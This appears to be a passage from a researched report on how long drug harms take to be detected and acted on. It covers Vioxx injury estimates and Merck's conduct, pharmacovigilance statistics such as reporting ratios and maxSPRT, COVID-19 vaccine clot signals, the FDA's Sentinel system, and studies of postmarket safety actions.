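| Detection | Approval, May 1999 | Merck gives VIGOR results to the FDA, June 2000 | 1 year 1 month |
| Acknowledgement | June 2000 | Withdrawal, September 2004 | 4 years 3 months |
| Reduction | September 2004 | Sales end, September 2004 | Almost none |

September 2004 is the better date for acceptance that Vioxx itself caused harm. The label change of April 2002 told doctors about the difference between Vioxx and naproxen, but Merck still attributed that difference to naproxen. Counting the label change as acknowledgement would give an acknowledgement lag of one year and ten months and a reduction lag of up to two years and five months, and the total would be the same.

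The first signal arguably came even earlier, because the theory about prostacyclin predates approval. If that theory counts as a signal, there was no detection lag. Like the Australian regulator's email about the Rock 'n Play, the theory rested on general knowledge and involved no injured user.

Vioxx's harm was detectable by the end of 2000 according to Jüni and colleagues' analysis, and by June 2001 according to Ross and colleagues'. Moslemzadeh and colleagues reach a similar date from British patient records. VIGOR had already given Merck and the FDA a reason to investigate by June 2000, so faster detection would have saved little time. The long delay came afterward, when pooling the trials or running a new one could have tested the naproxen explanation within a year or two.

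### How many people Vioxx injured

In November 2004, David Graham of the FDA's drug safety office told the Senate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States. Graham and colleagues published almost the same range in 2005, but for heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. The calculation multiplies exposure, the background rate and the increase in risk.

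American pharmacies had filled 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, of which 17.6 percent were for a high dose. The published range implies about 7.3 million person-years of use, or about 25 days per prescription. Graham and colleagues took a low background rate of 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years from one study and a high rate of 12.4 from another. They used a relative risk of 5 for the high dose, from VIGOR, and 2 for the standard dose, from APPROVe. With the low background rate, the excess is:

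- High dose: 1.28 million person-years × 0.0079 × (5 − 1) = about 40,000
- Standard dose: 6.02 million person-years × 0.0079 × (2 − 1) = about 48,000

This gives the 88,000 at the bottom of the range. The higher background rate gives roughly 140,000.

The relative risk of 5 is the weakest number here because it comes from 24 heart attacks and compares Vioxx with naproxen, which may offer slight protection against them. Graham and colleagues had also studied patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan, and found smaller increases. Compared with people who had stopped taking anti-inflammatory drugs, the relative risk was about 3.0 for the high dose and 1.23 for the standard dose. The standard-dose figure was compatible with no increase. Randomized trials handle confounding better than patient records do, which is a reason to prefer the trial figures, but the choice greatly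 affects the result. The next table applies different risk estimates to the same 7.3 million person-years.

| Source of the risk estimate | Extra events in the United States |
|---|---|
| British regulator's estimate for all COX-2 inhibitors, 3 per 1,000 patients a year | 22,000 |
| Kaiser Permanente patients | 31,000–49,000 |
| APPROVe, 7.2 per 1,000 patient-years | 53,000 |
| Graham and colleagues' published range | 88,000–140,000 |

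Only some of these rows include strokes, so they do not all count the same events. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that Vioxx caused tens of thousands of injuries, while a figure above 100,000 depends on the more pessimistic assumptions. The extra harm also depends on what patients would have taken instead. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who served on VIGOR's safety committee, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the older drug diclofenac might be just as dangerous. If so, Vioxx did little extra harm to patients who would otherwise have taken diclofenac.

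Estimates of deaths are even less certain. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, attributes a figure of 40,000 to 60,000 fatal events to Graham and colleagues. Multiplying their range by 44 percent, the national death rate for heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, gives roughly that figure. The trials did not show extra deaths. APPROVe had ten deaths in each group, but it was too small to rule out an increase.

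Moslemzadeh and colleagues give a much larger possible total of 1.3 million injuries worldwide. In APPROVe, 3.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 percent on placebo, an excess of 16 per 1,000. Multiplying this by 80 million users gives 1.28 million. But the trial's Vioxx patients took the drug for an average of 2.4 years, so the multiplication assumes that the 80 million users also averaged 2.4 years, or 192 million person-years in total.

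American use was far below that. If only a quarter of the 80 million users were American, their 7.3 million person-years of use would average about four and a half months each, and a larger American share would make the average shorter. If patients elsewhere took Vioxx for equally long, the worldwide total would be about 29 million person-years. At APPROVe's rate of 7.2 extra events per 1,000 patient-years, that comes to about 210,000 injuries, a sixth of the larger figure.

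The estimate may also be too low. Langton and colleagues point out that APPROVe's patients had a low risk of heart disease, and that people with inflammatory arthritis probably have a higher one. Doubling the background rate would double the estimate to about 420,000, still far less than 1.3 million. If Merck was right that the risk began only after 18 months, the true number would be much lower.

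### Merck's conduct and its defense

Much of the evidence against Merck comes from documents that plaintiffs' lawyers obtained. An internal memo from July 2000, for example, showed that at least two of the VIGOR paper's authors knew of the three missing heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the paper, told CBS News that he learned of them only in November 2005, when lawyers produced the memo at a deposition.

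Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cutoff date it had set in advance. Fixing a cutoff is a normal way to prevent researchers from choosing a convenient moment to stop counting, but the authors could still have mentioned the later cases. These would have mattered to readers because all three patients had a low risk of heart attack. Among patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, nine heart attacks on Vioxx against four on naproxen could easily be chance, but the later cases raised the Vioxx count to twelve. Unlike the paper's readers, the FDA had the fivefold figure in its files by February 2001.

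Merck had also tested Vioxx as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an internal analysis from April 2001 that combined two of these trials and found significantly more deaths among patients on the drug. Merck did not promptly publish the analysis or give it to the FDA, and the papers on the trials described Vioxx as "well tolerated." Withholding the analysis was more serious than the VIGOR omission because it kept information from the FDA while the agency was deciding on the drug's label.

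A third trial, ADVANTAGE, again compared Vioxx with naproxen, and McHenry reports that the published paper omitted some of the deaths. The paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft and supplied the cardiovascular data. A senior Merck researcher described the heart risk as "clearly there" in emails that became public in November 2004. Merck had also given its sales staff a document, "Dodge Ball Vioxx," on how to answer questions about the drug.

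Merck denies acting improperly. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) wrote for the company that its marketing had given "balanced and accurate information" about benefits and risks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the FDA's 2001 warning letter. Merck has better arguments about the science. Regulators had accepted the naproxen explanation, and the company withdrew the drug within days of learning that APPROVe had shown a risk compared with placebo. Krumholz, who had read many of the internal emails, saw no sign that anyone at Merck meant to hurt people and thought employees had believed in the drug too much. Silman said that the VIGOR safety committee, whose members Merck paid, "probably didn't have all the information we needed."

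By late November 2005, Merck faced about 7,000 lawsuits. A Texas jury had awarded a widow $253.4 million in August, which Merck said it would appeal, and a New Jersey jury had cleared the company in November. In April 2006, another New Jersey jury held Merck liable for one man's heart attack but not for a second man's in the same trial. These verdicts are poor evidence about the drug, because the juries had to decide what caused individual heart attacks. If Vioxx doubles the risk, half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and there is usually no way to tell which ones.

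British regulators investigated whether Merck had withheld data and decided in November 2006 that they had too little evidence to prosecute. In 2011, Merck agreed to pay the US government $950 million. The Pharmaceutical Journal put the total cost of litigation at nearly $6 billion by 2014, a little over half of Merck's $11 billion in revenue from Vioxx.

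## How drug-safety monitoring finds harms, and which it misses

Regulators rely on doctors' reports of possible side effects to find injuries that trials miss, but these reports work much better for rare, distinctive injuries than for common ones. Many Vioxx users had heart attacks while Merck and its critics argued about trials. Their doctors could have reported each heart attack, but most reports arrived only after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Finding common injuries requires searching insurance claims or medical records.

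### From a doctor's suspicion to a signal

A spontaneous report is a voluntary report by a doctor, patient or company that a product may have caused an injury. Suppose a woman has a heart attack two months after starting a new painkiller. If her doctor suspects the painkiller, the doctor can report the case to the manufacturer or the national regulator. Staff there add the case to a database and code the injury with a standard medical term so that a computer can count similar cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) combines reports from more than 100 countries in VigiBase, a database that held over nine million reports by 2010. The FDA's drug database alone receives more than two million a year, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

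A single report proves nothing. A thousand may prove little more, because the database does not record how many people took the drug. Analysts therefore look at what share of a drug's reports concern a particular injury, and compare it with the share for all other drugs. A hypothetical database might contain these reports:

| | Heart attack | Any other injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
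| All other drugs | 5,000 | 495,000 | 500,000 |

Heart attacks make up 2 percent of the painkiller's reports and 1 percent of the reports for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

(20/1,000) ÷ (5,000/500,000) = 2.0

The reporting odds ratio uses the four inner cells and gives nearly the same answer when the injury is a small share of all reports:

(20 × 495,000) ÷ (980 × 5,000) = 2.02

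This ratio is based on only 20 heart attacks, so chance could have changed it considerably, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.2. Because the whole interval is above 1, many analysts would treat the result as a signal and start reviewing the individual cases.

The ratio compares reports, not patients, so it can change when the risk does not. If the painkiller also causes a harmless rash and doctors report it 1,000 times, heart attacks fall to 1 percent of the drug's reports, the ratio drops to 1.0, and the signal disappears. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* cautions that such ratios reflect the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends repeating an analysis in another country's database.

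### Under-reporting and publicity

Doctors report only a small fraction of the adverse drug reactions they see. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94 percent. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe reaction in which the skin peels away, as many as 96 percent of cases may go unreported.

Under-reporting does not change the ratio if it is uniform. If doctors reported a tenth as many injuries of every kind for every drug, the painkiller's ratio would still be 2.0, though with two heart attacks instead of 20 it could no longer be distinguished from chance. The greater problem is that doctors report an injury only if they suspect the drug. A doctor who knows that painkillers irritate the stomach will suspect the painkiller when a patient has a bleeding ulcer, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old with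 arthritis needs no special explanation. If doctors therefore reported only five of the 20 heart attacks in the table but all of the other injuries, the ratio would fall to 0.5, and the drug would appear to protect the heart.

Publicity has the opposite effect. After a newspaper links the painkiller to heart attacks, doctors and patients may remember old cases and report 200 of them. The ratio then rises to about 17, even though the number of people who had heart attacks has not changed. This is called stimulated reporting. An analyst cannot tell from the ratio alone whether a jump means the drug has become more dangerous or results from publicity.

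### Vioxx in the WHO database

Both problems affected the reports on Vioxx. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, counted heart attack reports in VigiBase quarter by quarter. They used a cautious version of the reporting ratio, which pulls estimates from small numbers of reports toward 1. They treated a result as a signal only if there was roughly a 95 percent probability that the true ratio was above 2.

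The first heart attack in the count entered the database in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after Vioxx was approved. The ratio crossed the threshold in the last quarter of 2004, just after Merck withdrew the drug, and peaked in the second quarter of 2008, more than three years after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database, 2,260 (93 percent) happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only afterward.

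Patadia and colleagues suggest that official warnings made doctors more confident about reporting, and that lawyers may have encouraged some reports. American records support the idea about lawyers. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, an analysis of the FDA's database, found that physicians filed most of the early reports on Vioxx. After the VIGOR trial was published in November 2000, physicians' reports stayed level while lawyers filed substantially more.

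The American data also suggest that the WHO date is too late. Heart attacks made up a large part of the American reports from the drug's introduction in 1999, yet none appeared in Patadia's count until 2003. A likely reason is that the team counted cases coded as "acute myocardial infarction" and two less common terms, but not those under the separate code "myocardial infarction." A broader search might have found a signal sooner.

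### Testing the same records every month

Active surveillance means regularly analyzing existing records, such as insurance claims, without waiting for reports. If an insurer pays for a patient's painkiller and later for a hospital stay after a heart attack, its records show both, even if nobody has connected them. The records also include patients who took the drug and stayed well, so analysts can calculate a rate of injury instead of a share of reports.

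Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If analysts test each month's data separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, a harmless drug has a 71 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm in two years. The maximized sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT) allows repeated checks while holding the total chance of a false alarm to a chosen level.

At each check, the analyst multiplies the background rate by the exposure so far to get μ, the number of injuries to expect if the drug is harmless. The records contain c actual injuries. If the drug multiplies the risk by RR, the probability of seeing exactly c injuries follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of separate events:

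e^(−RR·μ) × (RR·μ)^c ÷ c!

Dividing this by the same expression with RR = 1 gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a harmful drug would explain the count than a harmless one:

RR^c × e^(−(RR − 1)μ)

Nobody knows the true RR, so the test uses the value above 1 that makes the ratio largest. That value is c/μ, the observed count divided by the expected count. Substituting it and taking the natural logarithm gives the test statistic:

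LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

If c is no larger than μ, the statistic is zero. The analyst raises a signal the first time the statistic reaches a critical value, which is set before monitoring begins and depends on how long monitoring will last and how many false alarms the analyst will tolerate. In the following example, the critical value is 3.5.

| Time since launch | Expected heart attacks | Observed heart attacks | LLR |
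|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 9 | 1.74 |
| 9 months | 7.5 | 14 | 2.24 |
| 12 months | 11 | 22 | 4.25 |

The signal comes at 12 months. An analyst who planned to check only once could use a lower critical value, about 1.35, for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Using that value at every check would have given the signal at six months, but also many more false alarms about harmless drugs.

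If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks by only 40 percent, the statistic typically reaches 3.5 when about 69 heart attacks have occurred and 49 were expected. At a background rate of one heart attack per hundred people a year, this takes about 4,900 person-years, close to the 5,625 that the simpler background-rate formula gave for the same risk.

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (Brown et al., 2007) tested maxSPRT on old records from nine American health plans. The study covered five drug-injury pairs with a well-established link and two with no known link. The drugs included Vioxx and cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause severe muscle breakdown. The test detected four of the five known harms between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no alarm for the other two pairs.

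Finding four out of five is encouraging, but two harmless pairs are too few to show how often the method would raise false alarms. A method that wrongly flagged one in five harmless pairs would still have a 64 percent chance of flagging neither of these two.

### Looking for Vioxx in old records

Several teams have since asked when medical records would have revealed the harm from Vioxx. Patadia and colleagues used seven European databases covering about 30 million people to compare heart attack rates when people were and were not taking the drug. They found a relative risk of 4.5 (confidence interval 2.84 to 6.72) in the third quarter of 2000, about four years before the signal in VigiBase.

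The date is impressive, but the relative risk is suspiciously high. APPROVe, the trial that led to the withdrawal, found that Vioxx about doubled the risk, and the European estimate itself fell to around 2 over the next few years. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not correct for confounding. In 2000, their databases recorded 49 heart attacks over about 5,562 person-years of Vioxx use, or 8.8 per 1,000 person-years. Graham and colleagues had used background rates of 7.9 to 12.4 to estimate how many Americans Vioxx had injured. European background rates may have been lower, but the early European users apparently had heart attacks about as often as similar Americans would have without the drug. The relative risk was probably high partly because people who do not take arthritis drugs tend to be younger and healthier.

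Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, found an even earlier warning in heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without checking which patients had taken Vioxx. They kept a running total of each month's departure from the 1997–1998 average and set a threshold that the total would cross by chance about once in 50 months. The total first crossed it in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale, when admissions were 9.3 percent above normal. A longer run above the threshold lasted from November 2000 to October 2004, a month after the withdrawal.

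The January 2000 rise was too large for Vioxx to explain, even though the timing closely matched the drug's dates. American pharmacies filled about 22 million prescriptions for Vioxx and its rival Celebrex in 1999. If each prescription lasted 25 days and both drugs carried the excess risk found in APPROVe, they caused about 11,000 extra heart attacks and strokes that year. Nearly a million Americans a year go to the hospital with a heart attack, so the drugs could have raised admissions by only about 1 percent. The first alarm was probably a coincidence or the result of some other change at the hospitals.

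The British and Danish studies deal with confounding more carefully. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records to identify 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure between 1999 and 2004. In a nested case-control study, they matched these patients with 10,745 other Vioxx users of the same age and sex at the same practices, and compared how many in each group were taking the drug at the time. Since everyone in the study had used Vioxx, this avoided comparing arthritis patients with healthy people. Current use raised the risk by 18 percent relative to past use. When the team repeated the analysis using only the records available after one year, two years and so on, the increase first became statistically significant after three years.

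Their other analysis used a case-crossover design, which compares each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. Fixed characteristics such as sex or a family history of heart disease cannot distort this comparison. Patients had taken Vioxx in 42 percent of the periods just before an event and in 29 percent of the earlier ones. The estimated increase in risk was 83 percent over the whole study. After two years, the increase was statistically significant, with a relative risk of 3.94.

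The early figure is probably too high. When use of a drug is growing, a patient is more likely to be taking it this month than a year ago, whether or not it is dangerous. Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that this growth inflates the result of a case-crossover study, and use of a new drug usually grows fastest in its first years.

A case-time-control design corrects for such trends by making the same comparison over time in people who did not have a heart attack, and removing any increase seen in them. Abbasi and colleagues applied this design to Danish health registers in 2025. According to Moslemzadeh and colleagues, it would have revealed the link between Vioxx and heart attacks after a year and a half. A cohort study, which follows users and a comparison group forward in time, needed three and a half years in the Danish registers.

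| Records | Comparison | First signal |
|---|---|---|
| Two Boston hospitals | Monthly admissions with the 1997–1998 average | January 2000 |
| Seven European databases | Vioxx use with no use | Third quarter of 2000 |
| Danish registers | Same patients at different times, corrected for trends | After 1.5 years |
| British general practices | Same patients at different times | After 2 years |
| British general practices | Current users with past users | After 3 years |
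| Danish registers | Cohort of users with a comparison group | After 3.5 years |
| WHO voluntary reports | Share of reports with the share for other drugs | Fourth quarter of 2004 |

### The advantage of hindsight

Each of these teams knew which drug to examine and which injury to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to watch many drugs for many injuries. Checking 50 new drugs for 100 possible injuries each would take 5,000 tests. If all the drugs were harmless and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 250 tests would still indicate harm. The regulator would have had to pick out a real signal about Vioxx from among such false alarms.

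The researchers also set their thresholds long after the event, and even the conventional ones affected the results. Patadia and colleagues required a relative risk of at least 2. The relative risk in APPROVe was 1.92, so an unbiased estimate of the same size would have fallen just short, and confounding may partly explain why the European signal appeared early. The British team tested its data at five points without using a stricter threshold to account for the repeated tests, as maxSPRT would. Its positive results were strong enough that a modest correction would probably not have changed them. Researchers would also have received the records late, by six months to a year according to Patadia and colleagues.

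More troubling, reasonable methods could differ by years in when they showed the harm, even with the same country's records. In May 2001, an analyst with the British data would have had a relative risk of 3.94 from the case-crossover study, but one of 1.48, compatible with no effect, from the case-control study. Merck could have cited the second result or asked for a comparison with a similar drug. When the Danish researchers compared Vioxx with Celebrex, they found no clear excess of heart attacks. Celebrex may also raise the risk, so this result does not show that Vioxx was safe, but it would have given a doubtful regulator another reason to wait.

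Because the FDA had the VIGOR results by June 2000, active surveillance could not have detected the harm much sooner. It would have been more useful in the dispute over naproxen, since the British and Danish analyses did not depend on comparisons with that drug. Such results in 2001 or 2002 would have given regulators better grounds to demand a placebo-controlled trial.

### Blood clots after COVID-19 vaccines

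Voluntary reports worked much better at detecting a rare injury in 2021. The COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Janssen both use a modified adenovirus, a common type of virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells. Britain began giving the AstraZeneca vaccine to the public on January 4, and the European Union authorized it on January 29. By mid-March, doctors had reported a few patients with an unusual combination of blood clots, some of them in the veins that drain the brain, and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

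The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), a statement from mid-March, counted 469 reports of clots of all kinds after vaccination, fewer than the agency would have expected in the general population. The agency concluded that the vaccine did not increase the overall risk of clots, but remained concerned about the unusual cases in younger people. A low count of voluntary reports is weak reassurance, since doctors report so few of the injuries they see. But the agency was right to consider the unusual cases separately, because a few dozen extra clots would not have stood out among hundreds of ordinary ones.

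*AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*, from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, reports that by March 22 the European database contained 62 cases of clots in the veins of the brain and 24 in the veins of the abdomen. Eighteen of these patients had died. About 25 million people had received the vaccine in Britain and the European Economic Area, so the rate was roughly one case per 290,000 people vaccinated. By the rule of three, a trial would have had to vaccinate about 870,000 people and find no cases to rule out a risk of that size.

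On April 7, 2021, the European Medicines Agency concluded that unusual blood clots with low platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect of the AstraZeneca vaccine. By then about 34 million people had received it, according to Healio's *European regulators say blood clots very rare side effect of AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). The agency suggested that the clots might result from an immune reaction similar to one that the blood thinner heparin sometimes causes. At its April meeting, the agency's safety committee was also investigating clots after the Janssen vaccine, according to *PRAC April 2021 conclusions and additional review on Vaxzevria*, a notice from the Belgian medicines regulator, FAMHP.

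The agency expressed concern about ten weeks after the first public injections in Britain and accepted a possible link at 13 weeks. For Vioxx, detection and acknowledgement together took more than five years. Yet the APPROVe trial found about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 patients on Vioxx, roughly 2,000 times the reported rate of the vaccine clots. Doctors noticed the clots because they hardly ever saw that combination of symptoms in anyone else.

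The reaction was also easier to detect because the vaccine reached millions of people within weeks and doctors knew when each patient had received it. Most doctors were watching for side effects because the vaccination campaign was being followed around the world. An equally distinctive reaction to an obscure drug that patients take for years would probably have taken longer to find.

### What became of 603 signals

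A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential safety signals from its database of voluntary reports. The entries are brief. In the list for April to June 2022, for example, several brands of the drug everolimus appear beside the words "drug interaction," with a note that the agency is evaluating the need for action.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed up all 603 potential signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them. It acted on 322 (78 percent of those resolved) and closed the other 91 without action. Nearly every action included a change to the drug's label, and in 59 cases the FDA also issued a public communication about the risk.

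The 78 percent figure does not measure how many alarms from voluntary reports are real, because FDA staff had already discarded many weak leads before publishing the list, and adding a sentence to a label is an easy precaution that does not require proof. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for outside evidence on 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. Among the signals the agency had resolved, they found relevant published research on 57, and it supported the FDA's decision in only 17. Most of the publications were reports of single cases or small groups of patients, which add little to the voluntary reports. The researchers conclude that the FDA either relies on evidence it does not publish or should evaluate signals more thoroughly. Some of the unsupported warnings may still be correct, because a handful of well-described cases can be good evidence when the injury is distinctive.

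On March 11, 2026 (RAPS, *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*), the FDA launched a single database for adverse event reports. It replaces seven older ones, which together handled about six million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices and other products. The FDA now publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. This may help outsiders notice a cluster of unusual cases sooner, but it doesn't help with common injuries that doctors never think to report.

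### Sentinel

The same 2007 law required the FDA to set up a system of active surveillance, now called Sentinel. It draws mainly on insurance claims. The FDA's contractor sends each insurer the same program, and the insurers run it on their own records and return only summary results. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the system was collecting new data on 128.7 million people in April 2024 and held 1.3 billion person-years of data in all.

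The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to examine suspicions that began elsewhere. In one case, staff read a published report about a baby who had dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a type of heart drug called a beta-blocker. They used Sentinel's claims data to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. After considering the results along with voluntary reports and data from poison centers, the FDA approved a new warning for all beta-blockers.

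From 2022 to 2024, the FDA worked on 86 studies in Sentinel. They contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 studies the agency decided it did not need to act. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a December 2025 meeting with drug companies, gives totals of 784 completed analyses and 12 label changes since 2016. Voluntary reports led to 319 label changes in the study of signals from 2008 to 2019, and they remain the main source of new warnings. But counting label changes undervalues Sentinel, because evidence that a suspected harm is absent can be just as useful to patients.

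Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody yet suspects. Without the VIGOR trial, finding Vioxx's harm would have required this kind of search. A program called TreeScan tests many diagnoses at once, from narrow categories to broad ones, and adjusts for the number of tests. The FDA tried it on three drugs in 2022 and made it routine soon afterward. For semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, TreeScan flagged nausea and constipation, which were known side effects, as well as obesity and sleep apnea, which many patients had before they took the drug.

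By December 2025, the FDA had screened eight drugs. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that, up to 2024, two screens produced alerts that warranted a closer look, and the agency closed both after a preliminary review. Perhaps the screened drugs have no common injuries that trials missed. The method has not yet detected an unknown harm in the way the Vioxx studies detected a known one.

Even a system as large as Sentinel can lack data on a new drug. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA was using Sentinel to monitor 12 drugs for risks it had identified at approval. For seven of them, it was still checking whether enough people were taking the drug to make a study feasible.

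Insurance claims lack the detail needed to study many drug risks, and adding more patients would not solve this. According to a review cited in a Sentinel System presentation (2024), the FDA judged the system unable to address 197 of the 330 safety concerns the agency considered between 2016 and 2021, often because the claims contained too little clinical information. For example, a claim records that an insurer paid for a blood test but may not include the result. The FDA is adding medical records, which contain more detail, for about 25 million people.

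The 2022 trials of TreeScan left out cancer and harms to pregnancies. By the time a cancer appears, the patient may have changed insurers. Gradual harms are also hard to find in claims. In 2023, the FDA opened an inquiry into whether semaglutide and related drugs lead to intentional self-harm, and used Sentinel to investigate. A suicide attempt that ends in a hospital stay appears in claims with a date and a diagnosis, but a mood that worsens over several months doesn't appear if the patient never mentions it to a doctor.

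## How long new drugs take to receive a safety action

Cohort studies can help estimate how often new drugs prove harmful, which the histories of Vioxx and other withdrawn drugs cannot show. These studies start with every drug that a regulator approved in a given period, then record how many later received a safety action and how soon.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) tracked all 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, 130 of them (23.2 percent) had received at least one of three actions: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a boxed warning (the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label) added after approval, or a public safety communication from the FDA. Only 1.4 percent had been withdrawn for safety reasons, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments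 Act*.

The time from a drug's approval to its first safety action is roughly the detection lag plus the acknowledgement lag, because the regulator usually first acknowledges a risk publicly when it takes action.

### Before and after the 2007 reform

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which led to Sentinel. Until then, the FDA could negotiate a new warning with a manufacturer but could not impose one. The agency had taken 22 months to add the VIGOR results to Vioxx's label. The law set deadlines for such negotiations and let the FDA order a label change if they failed. It also let the agency require companies to run trials after approval and adopt plans for managing a drug's risks.

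Doernberg and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after March 25, 2008, when the reform took effect:

| | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Drugs with an action within five years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to that action | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Middle half of those times | 2.0–4.2 years | 1.3–2.5 years |

The fall in the median from 3.1 to 1.8 years is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.004). But the researchers found no statistically significant difference in the time to first action when they compared all the drugs, including those with no action. Both results can be true because the median covers only drugs that received an action within five years, so it falls if the FDA acts sooner or if actions in the fourth and fifth years become rare.

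The table suggests that both happened. About 5 percent of the older drugs received an action within two years, compared with 7 percent of the newer drugs within 1.8 years. By about three years, the groups were nearly level, at 10 percent and at least 11 percent. Over the next two years, another 10 percent of the older drugs received a first action, but at most 4 percent of the newer ones did. If the newer drugs had received late actions at the same rate as the older ones, their median would have been 2.5 years or slightly more. Quicker action therefore explains at most about half of the fall.

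The comparison of all the drugs was also imprecise. After adjusting for differences in drug type, Doernberg and colleagues estimated that the newer drugs took 0.40 times as long to receive a first action, but the confidence interval of 0.15 to 1.07 is compatible with a large improvement or none. According to AJMC, the researchers took the shorter median as a sign that the new powers worked but cautioned that their study could not establish cause.

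### Unfinished follow-up

An earlier study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), counted the same three kinds of action for 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. Of these, 71 (32 percent) received one, after a median of 4.2 years. This median is longer than either median in the table partly because it includes actions taken after the fifth year.

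By the end of 2024, a drug approved in 2001 had had 23 years to receive a safety action, but one approved in 2019 had had only five. If the 2019 drug had received no action by then, its record is censored, meaning that researchers know it went at least five years without one but not whether it will receive one later. Counting it as a drug that never receives an action makes the estimated share of drugs that ever receive one too low.

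The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the risk in each period using only the drugs still under observation. Suppose researchers follow 50 drugs for ten years and another 50 for only five. In the first five years, five drugs in each group receive a safety action, so 90 percent of the drugs remain without one. In the next five years, nine of the 45 drugs still under observation receive an action, so 80 percent of those remain without one. The estimated chance of going ten years without an action is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the estimated share with an action is 28 percent. Dividing the 19 drugs that received an action by all 100 would give 19 percent.

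*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covers 548 drugs approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 10.2 percent had acquired a new boxed warning or left the market. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which adjusts for the shorter follow-up of recent drugs, was 20 percent over 25 years. It assumes that recent drugs will fare as older ones did at the same age, which may be wrong if testing or monitoring has changed.

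Longer follow-up can also raise the median time to a safety action. Lasser and colleagues found that half of these actions came within seven years of approval. Lasser and others later extended the study to 748 drugs approved up to 2009, and The Hospitalist reported that half of the boxed warnings in that study came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the seven-year figure includes withdrawals, half of which came within two years. But some of the increase probably came from late warnings issued after the first study ended.

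For the same reason, the median wait among drugs that received an action can understate the wait for harmful drugs. Doernberg and colleagues' figure of 1.8 years describes 57 drugs and leaves out the other 339 approved after the reform. If another 57 of those are harmful, only half of the harmful drugs received an action within five years, and the median wait for a harmful drug is at least five years. Kaplan–Meier cannot correct for this, because nobody knows which of the drugs without an action are harmful. It can estimate only the share of all drugs, harmful or not, that receive an action by a given age. In Downing and colleagues' study, that share was 30.8 percent at ten years.

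### From the first report to withdrawal

The time from a drug's approval to a safety action includes both the time taken to detect the harm and the time taken to respond to it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measured these two stages separately for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn somewhere in the world, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, it dated the first report of the reaction responsible and the first withdrawal in any country. Among medicines launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to first report and three years from first report to withdrawal. The median from launch to withdrawal was ten years, because medians do not add up as averages do. Vioxx was withdrawn four years and three months after the VIGOR results, somewhat longer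 than the three-year median for the second stage.

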